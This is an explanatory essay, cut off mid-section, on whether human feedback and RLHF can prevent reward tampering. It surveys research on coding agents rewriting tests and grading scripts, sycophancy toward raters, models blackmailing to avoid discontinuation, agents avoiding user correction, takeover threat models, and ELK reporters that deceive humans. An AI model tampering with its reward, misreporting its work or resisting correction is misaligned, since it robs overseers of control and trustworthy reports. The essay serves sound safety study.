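# Can human feedback and training prevent reward tampering?

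## What reward tampering is and how feedback might prevent it

Reward tampering is when a learning system interferes with the process that produces its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring process turns the result into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes the actions that earned high reward more likely. A system that can edit the scoring code, or manipulate the people who rate it, can collect reward without doing the task. In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), the AI company Anthropic compared this to an employee hacking into the payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary.

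Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, build rewards out of people's judgements, so the people who judge are among the things a system could tamper with. Those judgements are also the most obvious remedy, because a person who notices tampering can rate it poorly. Whether more feedback would prevent tampering depends on how developers turn judgements into reward and which part of that process a system interferes with.

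### How judgements become rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on rewards derived from people's judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT. The team started from GPT-3, a model that predicts the next word of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. Training GPT-3 to imitate those answers, on a set of some 13,000 prompts, gave an initial policy. (The policy is the system under training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs.)

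Next, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt and a person ranks them. OpenAI's contractors saw between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real pair from a public dataset. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

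The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a single number r(x, y). The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. That probability is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two means people should choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The trained model predicts which answer people would pick, but people don't always agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that their reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training group with about 70% accuracy.

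In the last step, the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The algorithm maximises the average of r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one and β a weight. The second term penalises drift from the initial policy, because a policy that strays far enough can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. People's judgements reached the policy only through the reward model, which matters for tampering because an answer can earn reward without anyone looking at it. The developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the cycle, although most of OpenAI's comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained policies.

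The procedure worked, in the sense that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. The policy writes a program, a test suite runs it, and a pass earns reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys this method and a variant in which another AI model, rather than people, makes the comparisons. A grader is whatever scores an attempt, whether a person, a reward model, a test suite or an AI judge. Flattery doesn't influence a test suite, but the suite checks only what its tests cover. It also consists of files, which a coding agent with access to the same computer may be able to change.

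### Tampering, gaming and the line between them

The reward channel is everything between what a system did and the reward number that trains it: sensors, raters, reward model, scoring code and stored score. Reward tampering means getting reward by interfering with this channel. Reward gaming means getting reward by exploiting a flaw in what the channel rewards, without interfering with the channel. Reward hacking covers both, and most published rates of cheating count them together. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind, also distinguishes tampering from gaming.

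Video games illustrate the difference between gaming a reward and tampering with it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but also earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks. The scoring worked as the designers had specified, so this was gaming. Tampering would be possible in Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent could in theory use the bug to give itself a higher score.

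The distinction between gaming and tampering also appears in more realistic work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long engineering tasks, recorded both. One agent hard-coded fast paths for the functions it could see in the public tests, which is gaming. Another edited the script that collected its changes for grading, to hide edits to files outside the permitted area, which is an attempt at tampering. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) imagine an AI that manages an economy and earns reward from economic indicators. The AI would be gaming the indicators if it sacrificed whatever they leave out, and tampering if it influenced the survey methods so that reported unemployment fell while real unemployment did not.

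Kumar and colleagues also state the distinction between gaming and tampering formally. The person or program giving feedback supplies a value D, and the system receives c(s, k, D). Here c is a "corruption function", s is the state of the world, which the system's own actions help to determine, and k is the question the system asked the feedback provider. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that D reflects what the designer wants and that c passes D along unchanged. The system can game its reward if the first assumption fails and tamper with it if the second fails.

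Leike and colleagues listed four places where a system might tamper with the reward channel. The first is the human feedback. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotional states to get more "likes". The second is the code that computes the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a coding model write access to its own test environment, and the model rewrote the test function, replacing checks that could fail with print statements that always passed. Third, a system could falsify the inputs to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving. Fourth, a system could overwrite the stored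 score. Krakovna and colleagues picture a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward signal to a high value.

Flattery is harder to classify. Anthropic illustrates gaming with a model that praises a user's bad poem while noting in its private reasoning that the poem is bad. Wang and colleagues also group sycophancy with long-windedness, as exploits of surface features that raters like, and put test rewriting and reward tampering in a separate category of attacks on the environment. That seems right for a single compliment, which exploits the rater's existing weakness for praise without changing the rater.

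Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It encourages the user to depend on addictive games, because a dependent user's preferences are easier to predict and satisfy, and its ratings go up. The assistant has changed the rater, so later ratings no longer express the preferences it was meant to serve. This is tampering on the definition above, even though the assistant didn't change any code. Praise could also be tampering if, over months, it made a user less critical. For any influence on a rater, it is therefore useful to ask whether it alters the rater's judgement or exploits that judgement as it stands, though in practice the answer may be a matter of degree. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this for a route planner that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach.

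Deceiving a rater about the facts falls somewhere in between. Krakovna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand, meant to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. They treat this as a case of inaccurate human feedback, while Wang and colleagues list "camera-angle hacks" among attacks on the environment. Everitt and colleagues consider tampering with inputs a variety of gaming, which begins when a system changes the relation between the facts and the observations beyond the range the designer intended. By that test, the hand's behaviour looks more like gaming, since a hand has to move in front of the camera to do its job. Taping a photograph over the lens would be tampering. However, the test depends on the designer's intentions, which an observer can't learn from the system's behaviour.

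### Incentive, opportunity and disposition

Whether a system tampers depends on its incentive, opportunity and disposition. It has an incentive if tampering would raise its reward, an opportunity if it is able to tamper, and a disposition if it actually tends to tamper after training. A system can have some of these without the others. The agent in *OWE-Bench* that edited the collection script had the disposition but no incentive, because the grader worked from its own clean copy of the source and the checking code, so the agent gained nothing from the edit. In REALab, a simulated 3D world, the positions of physical blocks store the reward, so an agent has an incentive to push them. When Kumar and colleagues placed the blocks too far from the agent's usual path, it did not develop the disposition, because it did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible.

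Feedback does little to reduce an agent's opportunities to tamper. More ratings don't change its file permissions, for example. Those opportunities depend on engineering and on how closely the task is entangled with the grader. A robot arm can move boxes without affecting the person who scores it, but a conversational assistant has to talk to its rater. Kumar and colleagues add that opportunities grow with ability, since a more capable agent more easily finds ways to tamper and recognises when they are worthwhile.

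Feedback can remove the incentive to tamper, but only if somebody detects the tampering and the low mark reaches the training process. Everitt and colleagues instead analyse the causal routes from an agent's actions to its reward, to find designs that would not create the incentive in the first place. Feedback acts most directly on a system's disposition to tamper, because training shapes dispositions. A system could have both the opportunity and the incentive to tamper and still not do so, just as most employees with access to the payroll system don't tamper with it.

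### Five things that "more feedback" can mean

Proposals to prevent tampering with more feedback often don't specify what kind of feedback to add. The plainest reading is more labels of the same kind, such as another 30,000 rankings from the same contractors on the same sort of prompt. Leike and colleagues note that a large enough model could learn the correct reward function given unlimited data from the right distribution, in the extreme case by looking up the answer. With a realistic budget, success depends on how well the reward model generalises from the labels it has. Extra labels of this sort average out noise but provide no information about situations that never came up.

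Reward models, like other trained networks, predict reliably only on inputs that resemble their training data, and tampering is by nature unusual. Leike and colleagues therefore want feedback on states the system has never visited, including hypothetical ones, so that people can label an outcome as bad before it happens. They suspect that describing such cases in words may be more practical than simulating them.

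A developer might instead spend the money on better-informed raters. A rater who sees only the final answer cannot penalise the steps that led to it. Leike and colleagues propose "recursive reward modeling", in which assistants trained on simpler tasks help people judge harder ones. For example, a person could judge a novel without reading all of it if one assistant summarised the plot and another checked the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one level to the next.

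Feedback can also label tampering itself instead of rating general quality. People search for tampering, or train other systems to search for it, and mark each case as bad. Leike and colleagues compare this to a red team, a group that tries to get past a defence, and warn that the extra examples could cost too much. Kumar and colleagues see a more basic problem. They argue that penalising tampering works only if the overseers detect every form of it, and that the real world allows many more forms than a simulation with movable blocks.

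Finally, more feedback can mean repeated rounds, in which people judge the policy's behaviour as it changes. There is a strong case for using this against gaming. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game collapsed. With fresh feedback during training, people could have spotted the exploit and corrected it. Repeated feedback also helps with tampering, as long as people still see what the policy does and their corrections arrive intact.

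### The optimistic case

Human feedback might prevent tampering because, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who could never write a complex program may still recognise that an agent has deleted the tests, and can rate that below an honest attempt, even one that failed. Training the reward model on that rating lowers the reward for deleting tests, and further training then makes the policy do it less often.

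What a model learns from feedback may also generalise to cases that people did not label. Networks can learn fuzzy concepts from examples, such as the difference between cats and dogs, and they may also be able to learn that a user wants the system to leave its grader alone. Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. They hoped that reward modelling would become a single solution to a whole class of faults, including a system's incentive to disable its monitors when nobody is watching. They support this with a short existence proof. Let H be the set of all complete records of behaviour that avoid these faults. If H is not empty, then some reward function gives reward exactly when a record belongs to H, and any policy that maximises it will behave well. They acknowledge that the proof does not show whether anyone can learn that function from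 a practical amount of data. But they also suggest that a capable system may need less teaching, because broad competence might already require concepts such as fairness and cooperation, and feedback would then only have to point to them.

There is some evidence for this sort of generalisation. InstructGPT followed instructions about computer code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although its training data contained very few examples of either. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, by then working on alignment at Anthropic, reported that simple interventions had been very effective at steering the company's Claude models. Several models from early 2025 would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. His colleagues prepared some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic reward model data for this family of problems,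 and the measured rate fell to "essentially 0" from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Neither result is about tampering. Training rewards a model for following instructions in French, but a model that leaves an exploitable grader alone gives up reward, so success at the first does not obviously predict success at the second. Leike's evidence is more relevant because it concerns misconduct that people wanted to remove and apparently did. But he qualifies it by noting that people can still read and understand what the models produce, and that many current methods would work less well once they cannot.

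### Why a more accurate reward model may not help

Leike and colleagues had already identified a different obstacle in 2018. Better reward models can in principle solve gaming, because gaming exploits the reward model's mistakes, although they considered whether this would work in practice to be perhaps the greatest weakness of the whole approach. Tampering, however, "bypasses or changes the reward model". If an agent overwrites the stored score, the reward model's accuracy makes no difference, because its output never reaches the training algorithm. They suggested that preventing tampering might instead require protecting the integrity of the software and hardware that run the reward model, and of the feedback that trains it.

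At the time, Everitt and colleagues called the known examples "somewhat contrived" and thought that good software practice might be enough. The problem is less remote now that coding agents routinely work with the kinds of files that are used to grade them, but the proposed remedy has worked in at least one such setting. With the clean copy in place, no attempt to tamper with the grader in *OWE-Bench* raised a score. Human raters are harder to secure because this remedy can't be applied to people. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable.

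They also address the existence proof. They agree that a reward function that examines the complete record of an agent's behaviour can withhold reward from an agent that has falsified its inputs. But it does not in general stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original can no longer penalise anything once it has been replaced.

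## Formal arguments about incentives and what feedback data can show

The point about replaced reward functions comes from a wider analysis by Everitt and colleagues, who treat an agent and its reward channel as a system of causes and effects. They distinguish the intended reward function, which expresses what the user wants, from the implemented one, which is the program or reward model that computes the agent's reward. Both have the form R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a set of parameters, such as the weights of a reward model. At time t the agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), but the user wants it to receive R(Sₜ; Θ*), which uses the intended parameters. The implemented parameters have a time index because they can change while the agent is acting, possibly because of the agent's own actions.

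### The path rule

Everitt and colleagues draw each variable as a node and add an arrow wherever one variable can directly affect another. They ask whether tampering is an "instrumental goal", meaning that the agent has both the opportunity and the incentive to tamper. One variable can influence another only along a path of arrows, so tampering with the reward function can be an instrumental goal only if a path leads from one of the agent's actions, through the function's parameters, to a reward. For tampering with the function's inputs, the path must run through those inputs, for example from an action to a camera image to a reward.

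If there is no path, the agent cannot gain by tampering, however capable it is, but if there is a path, it still may not gain, because an arrow only means that one thing can depend on another. For example, if the path runs through a reward function that already gives the maximum score in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing that function. Showing that an incentive exists requires giving numerical values to the relationships that the arrows represent.

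### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid that contains an agent, a user, a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves objects by walking into them. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward multiplies each count by a parameter, which is either +1 or −1. Each parameter has its own tile and changes sign when the agent stands on that tile. When the agent visits the user's tile, both parameters are set to their intended values. Both start with the wrong sign, so the agent gains reward for rocks in the goal area and loses it for diamonds.

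| Parameters | Best arrangement for the agent | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: diamond −1, rock +1 | Both rocks in the goal area, diamond outside | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected: diamond +1, rock −1 | Diamond in the goal area, rocks outside | 1 | 1 |
| Tampered: both +1 | All three in the goal area | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises observed reward will set both parameters to +1 and push everything into the goal area. It then receives three times the reward an honest agent could get under the corrected parameters, while the user gets a worse result than if the agent had done nothing.

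The user's corrections don't solve this. Visiting the user lowers the agent's maximum reward from 2 per step to 1, so the agent gains by avoiding the user. If it does visit, it can then raise that maximum from 1 to 3 by stepping on the rock tile, because the correction resets the parameters but leaves the tile in place. More generally, a reward function that a user can correct has to be changeable, and the agent's actions may then affect how it changes. Everitt and colleagues describe agent designs that remove this way of gaining reward, for instance by having the agent judge future states with its current reward function, but ordinary feedback does not remove it.

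Frequent correction could still reduce how much reward the agent gains by tampering. If the user reset the parameters every ten steps, the agent would have to keep returning to the tiles. If the user undid each change before the next reward arrived, tampering would gain the agent nothing. The diagram would contain the same path in both cases, so it isn't enough on its own to determine how strong the incentive is. The agent would also gain by delaying or preventing the user's corrections.

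Both the user and the agent can change the parameters, so a definition of tampering has to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Everitt and colleagues have the designer state the conditions under which the implemented reward function should come to match the intended one. In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk round the user or step on the parameter tiles. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by breaking one of these conditions.

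Agents do learn to exploit a path like this when it is short. In another version of the grid, the agent could push around a word that determined which objects earned reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, report that a standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered that tampering increased its reward. It collected more reward than an agent designed to have no incentive to tamper, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. They built the grid to make tampering easy, so the experiment confirms the logic but doesn't show how often agents would tamper elsewhere.

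In a third grid, the agent can corrupt the reward function's inputs rather than the function itself. The agent sees only four tiles at a time. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to part of a camera lens. Once four fakes fill the view, it earns the maximum reward by walking to the goal area. But it can no longer see where it is going, because it and the reward function share the same view. With separate sensors, the agent could fool the reward function and still see. People who rate a language model's answers are usually separate from the model in this way, so a model that misleads its rater loses none of its own information.

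### When any reward might be corrupt

The agents in these grids maximise whatever reward they observe. A better-behaved agent might treat rewards as evidence about what its designers want and discount the ones that look wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines whether that would work. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function, like the one in Kumar and colleagues' model, turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands there.

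They measure performance by regret, which is the true reward an agent with full knowledge would have collected minus the true reward the actual agent collected. Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that the agent can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function in advance. Under that assumption, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst strategy.

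The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image in which the robot observes the same rewards. Suppose it observes a reward of 0.8 for baking cakes and 1 for standing in the shower. In one world, baking is truly worth 0.8, but the shower is worth 0 and the sensor wrongly reads 1. In the mirror world, the shower is truly worth 1, but baking is worth only 0.2 and the reward channel inflates it to 0.8. Because the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, it behaves the same way in both. Any strategy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other. The robot can hedge by splitting its time evenly, which gives a regret of 0.4 in either world, half the regret of always choosing the wrong activity. Observing more rewards of the same kind doesn't help the robot tell which world it is in, because they too are the same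 in both.

Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because without limits on how rewards can be corrupted, observed rewards have no dependable connection to true ones. Some assumptions that sound generous are not enough to restore the connection. Suppose that certain states are known to be safe, only a few others are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues construct cases that meet all these conditions, with just two corrupt states, in which the careful agent does as badly as the one that simply maximises observed reward. Both lose 1 − 1/n per step on average, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, the average loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

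The careful agent fails because it cannot tell which readings are false. After visiting every state, it settles on the one that seems best. But that state and the one that seems worst may be the two corrupt ones, with true values close to the opposite of what the agent observed.

This is a worst case. The careful agent does as well as possible on average if its initial beliefs about corruption are right, but it cannot get those beliefs from the rewards themselves. The same paper proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if it also gets feedback about a state from elsewhere, through channels that are mostly reliable.

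### Two explanations of the same rewards

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne applied a similar idea to much more capable agents in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument by imagining a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and a computer passes them to an agent as its reward. By assumption, there are no mistaken raters and no flawed measure to game, so anything that still goes wrong does so because reward has to reach the agent through physical equipment.

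As the agent learns which actions bring reward, at least two hypotheses fit its experience. The world hypothesis (Cohen's distal model) is that reward equals the number on the box, and the record hypothesis (Cohen's proximal model) is that reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers are the same as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

More clean observations cannot change the agent's odds between the two hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Here both hypotheses give every clean observation the same probability, so the ratio is always 1. An agent that began with even odds, or with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the world hypothesis, will still have those odds after a million clean observations.

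*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) describes a more general version of this ambiguity. It defines the "training-compatible goal set" as the set of all goals consistent with the rewards given in training. More training data shrinks the set only if some goal in it conflicts with the new rewards.

To separate the world hypothesis from the record hypothesis, the agent needs a case in which the box and the camera disagree. For example, it could hold a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. The agent receives what the camera sees, so the reward will be 1, which shows that the world hypothesis is false. Data that can separate the two hypotheses therefore favour the record hypothesis, which the designers don't want, unless somebody intervenes to change the reward.

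In an older argument by Ring and Orseau, experience also pushes an agent towards tampering. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes it, the agent may have access to a "delusion box" that can rewrite its observations, including its reward. Using the box gives a constant reward of 1, which is higher than the average reward without it. The agent starts out unsure whether the box exists, but exploration can make it arbitrarily close to certain, and at some point it expects more reward from using the box than from not using it. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to seek knowledge instead of reward would not consistently use the box.

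### From ambiguity to tampering

An agent could be uncertain between the two hypotheses without ever acting on that uncertainty, so Cohen, Hutter and Osborne need further premises to conclude that it would act. They first assume that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen supports this by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few plays working out what earns points. He concedes that an agent can do some narrow tasks well without such reasoning. Critics object that reward shapes a trained system without becoming one of its goals, and the premise assumes an agent for which that objection fails.

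The agent must also plan sensibly under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth getting. Suppose it gives the record hypothesis a probability p, could gain an extra g reward per step by controlling the record, has N steps left and expects to lose c reward by testing. Testing is then worthwhile if p × g × N is greater than c. In Cohen's example of a pointless test, the odds are a billion to one and only five rewards are still to come, so p × g × N is at most five billionths. With a probability of one in a thousand, a gain of 0.1 per step and a million steps left, it is 100. The argument therefore doesn't require the hypotheses to be equally plausible, and the more steps the agent has left, the smaller p can be while still justifying a test. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates this premise, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to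 produce agents that satisfy it.

The argument depends heavily on the next premise, that the agent does not initially consider the world hypothesis overwhelmingly more likely. Cohen says that this premise fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler theory than one about a planet on which a computer simulates a chessboard and somebody could interfere with the computer. A common way to formalise this preference for simplicity comes from algorithmic information theory, which is the basis of *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021). That paper describes the same incentive to intervene in the provision of reward. The formalisation halves a hypothesis's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it, so 30 extra bits make it about a billion times less likely. The chess program would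 need to describe the Earth and the computer from scratch, but an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers for its work can express the record hypothesis with few extra bits. A coding agent, for instance, can hardly do its job without knowing what a test file is.

That seems a good reason to doubt that the world hypothesis starts with a huge advantage in general-purpose systems, but it does not show that the two hypotheses start out close. Neural networks don't compute a simplicity prior explicitly, and which hypothesis their training favours is an empirical question.

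The interviewer raised the related possibility that an agent might fix on one explanation and never question it. In a game where the goal is a star that always appears on the right, for example, the agent may learn just to go right. Cohen replied that if an agent's past experience fits two hypotheses and it becomes certain of one, it will perform badly once the two lead to different predictions, so more capable agents should be more open-minded. This reply works best for agents that continue to see their reward. As Cohen acknowledged, agents in experiments of this kind may not be able to see it after training, and then they get no signal that would correct them.

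Experiments also have to use little of the time an agent cares about. Holding up a sheet of paper uses almost none of it for an agent that cares about a long future, but could use most of it for one that maximises only its next few rewards. Cohen accepts that sufficiently short-sighted agents should not behave as he describes. InstructGPT's training had a horizon of about this length, since the reward model scored each answer separately. Agents that work on a task for hours, with a reward at the end, have more time to experiment.

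Given these premises, the agent tests the record hypothesis, finds that it is correct and begins to maximise what the camera sees. Catastrophe follows only with two further premises. It must be possible for the agent to gain enough power to secure its reward permanently, and a much more capable agent must be likely to beat people in a contest over it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives a version in which an agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and then eliminates anyone who might remove it. The agent would also spend energy guarding against a comet, because even a tiny chance of losing all future reward is worth reducing.

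Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents. An agent that can't take control will be switched off if it does anything that looks bad, so it gets more reward by behaving well. Human oversight is therefore an effective deterrent for agents within some range of ability, provided that people notice bad behavior and respond to it. That condition isn't met when a coding agent rewrites its tests in training and still receives the reward.

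He is also sceptical about using somewhat superhuman AI systems to oversee a much more capable one. If the overseers would intervene in their own rewards given the chance, the more capable system could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument applies only if the overseers also meet the earlier premises, because an overseer that has a short horizon or does not aim at reward would have no use for the offer.

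### What penalties for tampering teach

The other interviewer asked whether people could just teach the agent that a covered camera doesn't count, by holding up a sheet of paper a few times during training. Cohen answered with the example of a button that people press to signal that a reward is wrong. The world hypothesis fits the new data unchanged, and the record hypothesis fits it after a slight change, to "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button".

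With human raters there is a third possibility between the world and the record, which is that reward tracks what the rater believes. The three hypotheses make different predictions about the same piece of bad work:

| Case | Reward tracks the world | Reward tracks the rater's belief | Reward tracks the recorded number | Reward the system receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater sees that the work is bad | Low | Low | Low | Low |
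| The rater mistakes it for good work | Low | High | High | High |
| The system edits the score and nobody notices | Low | Low | High | High |
| The system edits the score, and someone notices and restores a low mark | Low | Low | Low | Low |

A tampering attempt that people catch gets a low reward under every hypothesis, so penalising it doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses. Only attempts that people miss would distinguish between them, and the rewards in those cases favour the hypotheses that people want to rule out.

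Penalties can still remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent gains G from undetected tampering and loses L when caught, and people catch a fraction q of attempts. The agent then expects to gain from tampering only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L. If the penalty is nine times the possible gain, catching one attempt in ten is enough to remove the incentive. This argument favours feedback, and it holds even for an agent that believes the record hypothesis. But it assumes that the agent can't tell which attempts people will catch. An agent that can tell will make only the attempts that people will miss, so the average detection rate will no longer deter it.

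Penalties might also work by making the record hypothesis more complex, since each one adds an exception to it while the world hypothesis stays the same. Cohen thinks designers could perhaps use this to make the record hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it, and he would like people to investigate the idea. One obstacle is that a single exception, "unless someone notices", covers every penalty people could give, so once the hypothesis includes it, further penalties don't make the hypothesis longer.

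### Truthful reporters and human simulators

Developers might try to get around the limits of what people can see by asking the system itself. A system that has tampered with a camera presumably represents that fact internally, and feedback could train it to report what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, examined this idea and found the same ambiguity.

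Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that controls the many moving parts of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI searches over possible action sequences, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can look as good on video as one that stops a thief. They therefore add a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

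People train the reporter on cases that they fully understand. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, and if it tampers with the camera, the tampering is obvious. People hope that a reporter that answers correctly here will also answer truthfully when a stronger AI does something they can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching description. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor represents and answers with what a person would conclude from seeing the actions and the predicted video. The two agree on every case that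 people understand. When a stronger AI has replaced the diamond without any sign on camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

If training produced the simulator, it would approve plans that fool people, and the vault's AI would again have an incentive to tamper. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe, so it says yes when asked whether it is honest.

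Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator does not, so training on them favours the simulator. This matters most when the mistakes are predictable, since the simulator can't reliably reproduce random ones. Suppose raters answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get ten wrong in ways that a good model of the raters would predict. The simulator fits all 1,000 labels exactly. The translator has to treat the ten mistakes as noise, and even with an allowance for a 1% error rate, it gives the full set of labels a probability of 0.99⁹⁹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. Under the simplicity prior described earlier, the simulator could be about 80 bits longer than the translator and still be favoured. With ten times as many labels and the same share of predictable mistakes, that rises to about 800 bits. More feedback of the same kind therefore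 increases the simulator's advantage, which can be reduced by using raters who make fewer predictable mistakes.

Training may still produce the translator, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that the most natural way to answer questions is to translate that understanding directly. But translation may become harder as the predictor grows and its concepts move further from human ones, while the simulator only has to model a person. If the people have AI helpers, the simulator has to model the helpers too, so it also becomes more complex. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that many other reporters could fit the training questions, including ones that reason for themselves without imitating anybody, so ruling out the human simulator would not guarantee a truthful reporter.

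*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposed solutions in early 2022 and awarded $274,000 for the best. Many tried to make training prefer the translator even though both reporters fit the labels. One approach considers a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change between the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, since almost the same thing happened in both, while the simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty for abrupt changes should therefore favour the translator. However, the penalty has to use changes in the predictor's internal state to estimate changes in the world, and the two may not correspond. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes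 its state but makes it describe a very different world.

Other proposals reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Truthful answers carry information about hidden events that the simulator's answers lack. But a reporter could encode the same information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't check. Entrants found ways to block the simple codes, and the Alignment Research Center answered with more elaborate ones.

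Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they could find any coherent story in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples show that agreement with human labels does not guarantee truthfulness, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. For one proposal, which compresses the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, the Alignment Research Center expected a mixture in practice, with something like direct translation in some places and something closer to imitating people in others.

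## Whether training produces systems that pursue reward

Most of the formal arguments about tampering start with an agent that tries to maximise its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, for example, work out what such an agent would do. A critic could accept their reasoning but doubt that training produces such agents. Training uses reward to adjust the parameters that determine a network's behaviour, but the trained network may not pursue reward. If it doesn't, it might not tamper even when it could do so easily.

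### The objection that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people who expect trained systems to pursue reward misunderstand what reward does. His essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the simplest of these methods, the policy gives an answer y to a prompt x and receives a reward R. The algorithm then changes the parameters by a step proportional to R × ∇log π(y|x). The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and R only sets how far the parameters move along it and whether they move forwards or backwards. The formula doesn't require the network to represent R or to value it.

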